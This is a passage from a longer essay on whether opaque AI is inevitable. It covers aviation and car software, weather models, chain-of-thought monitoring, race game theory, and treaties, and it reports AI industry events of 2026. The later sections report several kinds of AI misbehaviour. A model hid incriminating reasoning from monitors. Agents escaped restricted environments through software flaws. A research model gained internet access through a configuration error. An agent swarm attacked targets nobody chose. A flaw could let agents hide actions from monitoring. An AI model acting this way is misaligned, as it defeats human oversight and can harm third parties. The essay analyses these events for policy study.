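Aviation regulators apply their standard before an aircraft carries passengers. For large airliners, they expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish such a low rate by testing alone. To be 95% confident, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years to fly that many.

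Aviation regulators examine how engineers developed the software. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept, engineers must link every requirement to the code that meets it, and the code back to the requirements. A reviewer can then look for unmet requirements and for code that no requirement calls for. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

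A learned component doesn't fit this method well. In a network trained to recognise runways, no line of code states what a runway looks like. The code consists mostly of instructions for multiplying matrices, and one photograph may be enough to run nearly all of it. The test would cover the code without showing whether the network can recognise a runway in fog.

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning systems that assist or work alongside people. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the component will perform well on new data. It also asks them to provide explanations suited to the people who use the system or investigate its failures. It doesn't require anyone to be able to read every weight. The guidance was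 a step towards binding rules and didn't provide a complete route to certification.

Aviation regulators don't prohibit opacity itself, but they require evidence that developers can provide much more easily for ordinary code, and the requirements are stricter when a failure could do more harm. As a result, airlines may have to wait years for learned systems that would perform better than existing ones, and some useful systems may never justify the expense of certification.

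### Driving without written rules

Car software moved in the opposite direction. In early 2024 Tesla widely released version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which still required a human driver to supervise it. The company said a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Such an end-to-end network turns camera images into driving decisions without separate, hand-written steps for identifying a situation and choosing a response.

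Tesla expected the network to handle situations that programmers hadn't anticipated, and to drive more smoothly. City streets create the same difficulty as Byrnes's tyres. A programmer can write a rule for a red light, but may not think of a police officer waving cars through it or a mattress in the road.

An earlier recall illustrates what Tesla gave up by adopting an end-to-end network. In 2022 the company recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because their software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Programmers had included this as a feature, so Tesla could disable it with an update. An end-to-end network could learn the same habit from human drivers, many of whom don't stop completely. Engineers would then have to change the training examples or add a separate restriction, and test whether the change had affected anything else.

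American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and regulators mostly intervene after a problem appears. A carmaker can therefore replace readable code with a neural network without first convincing an official that the network is safe. Both cars and aircraft can kill people, so danger alone doesn't explain why the two industries have selected different methods. The rules about who must provide evidence, and when, probably explain part of the difference. Another reason is that car software has to handle more varied conditions, which makes hand-written rules less effective.

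### Two weather models side by side

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted an opaque model without giving up a readable one. Its physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. Meteorologists can read those equations, although nobody could follow all the arithmetic in a forecast. In February 2025, ECMWF began running a neural network, the AIFS, operationally alongside the physical model.

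ECMWF reported that the network outperformed the physical model by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. Running both takes little more energy than running the physical model alone. ECMWF had good reasons to keep the physical model, which worked on a finer grid and produced more kinds of output. The network also depended on it. Its training data came largely from reconstructions of past weather made with a physical model, and each forecast started from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physical system had helped to produce.

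Weather forecasters have less need to read a model's internals because within days they can compare each forecast with measurements from all over the world. The pneumonia researchers had no such check. Their data couldn't show what would happen to asthmatic patients if doctors sent them home, because doctors had rarely done so. Even for weather, the check is weaker for rare events, such as a storm more violent than any in the training data, and meteorologists may then have more reason to consult the physical model.

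### Reasoning in readable text

Developers of language models have a partial substitute for readable weights. They train many models to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task. The weights that produce the text are still unreadable, and some of their computation may never appear in it. But the text can be informative, and developers get it without having to train a sparse network or write down rules.

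Developers may have to forgo some performance to keep a model's chain of thought informative. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the chain of thought too directly. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the text may look better but become a worse guide to what the model will do. They would therefore have to leave the text alone, even if training it would improve the product.

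In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues helped write a paper about this kind of monitoring. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the paper called it valuable but "fragile". That December, OpenAI described another way a company could spend money to make monitoring easier. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its text tends to be easier to monitor. But the longer reasoning takes more computation, so the company would have to accept higher running costs for the same quality of answer.

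On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

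OpenAI qualified the finding, noting that its evidence came largely from tests in which evaluators had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that other tests suggested Astra was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This result is encouraging, but it would be more so if Astra's reasoning were as informative as Sol's. To the extent that monitors rely on the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see.

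The cause of Astra's loss of monitorability is disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's looped transformers, which pass a model's internal numbers through the same layers several times. This lets the model do more work between written words, so it may be more efficient while needing to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI says the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to this design, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that claim. If OpenAI is right, returning to the older design would restore little of the lost monitorability.

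OpenAI still calls preserving the monitorability of reasoning "a core goal" of its research. It also monitors all external uses of Astra that involve tools, which it says takes significant computation. That computation increases how much text is monitored, but it doesn't make the text more informative. The safety overview doesn't mention any capability that OpenAI gave up to keep the reasoning informative, and the company released the model despite measuring the decline.

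A goal becomes a selection criterion only if missing it affects which model a company releases. If OpenAI had required each new model to be at least as easy to monitor as the last, Astra would have failed. Many of the experts Fortune quoted worried less about Astra than about competitors copying its design and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might."

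## Whether one developer can choose alone

Kokotajlo's worry would remain even if every developer preferred readable AI, because free choices can produce a predictable result. Commuters, for example, choose when to drive home and still cause a traffic jam at half past five. Whether opaque AI is inevitable depends on what each developer gains or loses by its choice, given what the others choose.

### A game for two developers

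Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a readable method and an opaque one. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B.

```
                     B readable     B opaque
A readable              3, 3           1, 4
A opaque                4, 1           2, 2
```

If B uses the readable method, A gets 4 from the opaque method and 3 from the readable one. If B uses the opaque method, A gets 2 from the opaque method and 1 from the readable one. The opaque method is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had used the readable method. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody forces either developer to choose the opaque method, but anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that both will.

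Now suppose that opaque systems sometimes cause accidents that hurt their own developer, so a developer who is alone in using the opaque method gets 2.5 instead of 4. If B uses the readable method, A now prefers it too, because 3 is more than 2.5. It is therefore stable for both to use the readable method, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. But it is also stable for both to use the opaque method, because a developer who switched alone would fall from 2 to 1.

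Which of these happens depends on trust. If A thinks that B will use the readable method with probability q, A can expect:

```
readable:   3q + 1 × (1 − q)     =  1 + 2q
opaque:     2.5q + 2 × (1 − q)   =  2 + 0.5q
```

A developer does better with the readable method only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other developer will also choose it. If each is 60% sure, both will choose the opaque method, even though both would prefer that they both use the readable one.

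More competitors make restraint harder to justify. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every rival also holds back, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of doing so. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 73%, which is enough. With four, it is 66%, which falls just short.

### Disasters that hurt everyone

Some people fear disasters that would hurt both developers, whoever caused them. Let L be the loss that each developer can expect if at least one of them uses the opaque method. Going back to the original payoffs, A now gets:

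| A's method | B readable | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 3 | 1 − L |
| Opaque | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If B uses the opaque method, A suffers L either way and still gains 1 by using it too. So both using the opaque method remains stable, however large L is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from a model of when competitors deploy a dangerous technology. In that model, competitors fear coming second, so they deploy early, as if there were no risk, and the prospect of a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter them.

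In the simpler game, a bigger catastrophe does give A more reason to choose the readable method. A should choose it whenever q, the probability that B will hold back, is greater than 1/L. If L is 1.5, q has to be above two-thirds, but if L is 10, it only has to be above 10%.

The table also assumes that a second opaque system adds no risk. If it adds as much as the first, A gets 2 − 2L when both use the opaque method, and if L exceeds 1, the readable method is better for A whatever B does. A developer who thinks "someone will build it anyway" is therefore claiming both that others won't hold back and that its own system would add little to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the first claim as one of the assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026)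 argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### How much safety a race leaves

Developers can also take more or fewer precautions, instead of choosing between two methods. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, model this choice with the following assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
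- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

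Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

```
s = μ / (e × n)      (or 1, if this comes to more than 1)
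```

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they give these chances of disaster for the same μ and e:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving teams information about capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks for speed, and if everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal (high μ), extra teams make it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3%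 for five. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity and μ are both low.

Reducing enmity always helps. Halving it in the example with five uninformed teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

If a readable method counts as a precaution, μ is large when a team's skill affects its performance much more than giving up readability does. This fits noisy data such as loan or court records, where readable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Language models are closer to the case where μ is small and competition pushes teams to take few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, which would include finding readable methods that give up less performance.

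The finding about information applies only to what teams know about each other's capabilities, whereas the two-developer game requires them to know about each other's restraint. In these two models, a company that publishes its benchmark scores and keeps its precautions secret is doing the opposite of what would help. The race model also has only one round, so no team can respond to a rival that takes fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the race model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm.

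### Copying the winners

The teams in that model work out their best strategy. In an evolutionary model, they copy whichever strategy has been doing better, which is closer to how AI methods spread. The Anh Han and his co-authors describe such a race in *To regulate or not* (2019). The race takes few development steps if a breakthrough is near and many if it is far off. Safe teams take precautions, which lower their payoff, and complete one step per round. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and move faster, but they risk an accident that hurts only themselves.

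A simplified example shows what can happen when the breakthrough is near and the prize matters much more than the cost of precautions. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a safe team needs 30 rounds to reach it. Unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, so they need 20, but with probability p an accident costs them everything. Teams that tie share the prize, and a slower team gets nothing. These are the average gains per round:

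| Team | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.67 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 5 × (1 − p) | 2.5 × (1 − p) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 33%. But if half the teams are safe and half are unsafe, the unsafe teams do better on average until p reaches 78%. Between those figures, teams that copy the more successful ones will become unsafe, and all will be worse off than if they had all been safe. Below 33%, both teams are better off skipping the precautions, so a rule requiring precautions would do more harm than good.

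That last result depends on the assumption that only the unsafe team suffers from its accident. An opaque system can also hurt its users, or people who don't use it. The larger their share of the harm, the less the developer's own losses will restrain it, and the lower the level of risk at which society has a reason to intervene.

### When competition makes technology look determined

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) argues that people can make every decision about a technology while its overall course still looks determined, because military and economic competition limit which choices last. A government may reject a technology that would strengthen its army or economy, but if its neighbours adopt it, the government has to do the same or risk defeat and decline. Eventually, most surviving arrangements are ones that help people compete, whatever else they do. Dafoe calls this military–economic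 adaptationism.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries.

Dafoe doesn't claim this holds everywhere. He thinks people who stress choice and people who stress constraint can each be right, depending most of all on the scale of analysis. Someone who followed Google's engineers for a few months would have seen them choose AlphaEvolve's short rule over a neural network, but someone comparing whole industries over several decades will mostly see neural networks spread wherever they perform much better.

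The mechanism also requires enough competition that those who refuse a better-performing system lose out. The hospitals that set aside the accurate pneumonia network in the 1990s were in no danger of being displaced by a hospital that used it. Dafoe's account therefore best supports conditional inevitability where rivals are closely matched and a small advantage is worth a lot, as with the companies that build the largest language models.

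### One restraint that held and one that failed

Governments have sometimes given up a useful technology together. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, but they damaged the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made being the only country still using CFCs less attractive. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes.

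Under the treaty, governments report how much of these chemicals their countries produce and trade. Scientists can check these reports by measuring CFCs, which spread through the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

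The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no comparable check. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged what had happened only in 1992. Even inspectors might have struggled to detect the programme, since the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

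Most countries may well have kept to the treaty. But governments had to rely on spies, defectors and accidents to learn whether a rival was cheating. In terms of the two-developer game, the treaty gave them little reason to raise q.

### Whether anyone could check

Scientists can't detect the use of a neural network by measuring the atmosphere. An applicant turned down by a bank can't tell from the decision alone whether the bank used an additive model or hundreds of boosted trees.

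Data centres that train the largest networks are easier to find than a laptop running a small one, because they need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But finding one shows how much computation someone has, not what they use it for, since the same chips could simulate the weather or search for readable programs. An agreement to limit the largest training runs might therefore be enforceable, but a ban on every opaque model would not be.

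An inspector inside the company would have a much easier job, because a program that multiplies its input by billions of unlabelled weights is hard to mistake for a list of written rules. The harder task is to confirm that the program the inspector sees is the one that serves customers. If a bank claims to use a readable model, the inspector can rerun that model on past applications and compare its results with the bank's actual decisions. Suppose the bank secretly uses an opaque model for 5% of applications, and it disagrees with the readable one on a tenth of those. Then one decision in 200 won't match, and a random sample of 600 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch.

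For language models, the inspector would also need an agreed definition of "readable". Developers could keep almost all of their opaque methods under a rule that accepted Steerling, in which only the last step is readable, but they would have nothing close to a modern chatbot if the rule rejected it. CFCs were easier to define, because a chemist can say exactly which molecules are CFCs.

### What developers did on their own in 2026

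In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A developer in the first game would behave in roughly the same way, since it refuses to be the only one that holds back.

By September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title that echoes a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, gives two main reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that:

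- companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It didn't commit on its own to the limits on progress, which would hurt a company far more if its rivals ignored them.

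*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

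*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and names competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China as the obstacles. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower one. A leading company can gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking, so the details of such a rule are worth examining closely, even though the company's dilemma is still real.

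In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns.

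These decisions resemble the version of the game in which accidents hurt the developer responsible. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop and didn't need a promise from Anthropic first. But outsiders couldn't fully confirm that the problems were gone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

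Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. This time no particular incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't seem to mind, but one day's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

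The delay is small given how fast the company had been moving. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and kept up that speed for the other 46, it would advance as far in a year as it would have in about 92 weeks at the old speed. In fact, smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but it announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

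Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build a more powerful one. Anthropic said in the announcement that it would experiment with waiting 14 days on its own. A company would do this if it believed the longer wait was right but feared losing ground to rivals that didn't wait.

### Promises to one another

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31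 January 2027. Auditors could give the companies better grounds for trusting one another, but a company that breaks the agreement loses little except its reputation, so the accord hardly changes the companies' incentives.

In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more definite proposal. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, with lower values being better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main evaluation set. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

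Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The first model divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80. The second divides it into 290 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/290 = 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. The companies could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, provided they also used the same test passages.

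A limit of this kind would also require companies to reveal how capable their models are. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but thought shared safety measures mattered more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such openness usually makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't agree to stop at a given point, whereas publishing the figures is meant to make such an agreement possible.

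The companies promised access to the evaluators who might check compliance. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls that commitment excellent but reports that the companies have held some access back to protect their intellectual property. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone took part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause both "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because Amodei expects great benefits from AI and thinks people can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons is about competition. If the other two are enough for him, a perfectly enforced treaty would not change his mind.

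Amodei now wants Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous training runs or releases, since only a law could bind every company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after the September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

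### Later, but by the same method

These measures all concern when companies train or release their models and how closely the models are watched. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced plans to replace its method with a more readable one. Pachocki wrote in November that modern AI still mostly depends on training a very large network to predict data, a simple process that is hard to interpret.

Delay could still make AI more readable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on. In the Price equation, a delay allows more time for change through the transmission term, because researchers can learn to read existing networks better while those networks stay in use. It doesn't change the selection term, so companies would keep choosing the same kind of network for the same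 reasons.

A developer could choose a readable method without waiting for its rivals if customers or staff rewarded it enough. Suppose the lone user of the readable method in the original game gets 2.2 instead of 1. A developer whose rival uses the opaque method then does better by staying readable, and the stable result is one developer of each kind. Amodei describes a real pressure of this sort, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

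His examples show that companies copy practices they can afford, but readable language models are much more expensive. If a company's computation doubled every six months, it would take three and a half to five years to cover the extra computation that Gao and colleagues' sparse models need. Anthropic's willingness to wait six weeks, with rivals a few months behind, is very little evidence about whether any company would accept a delay of several years.
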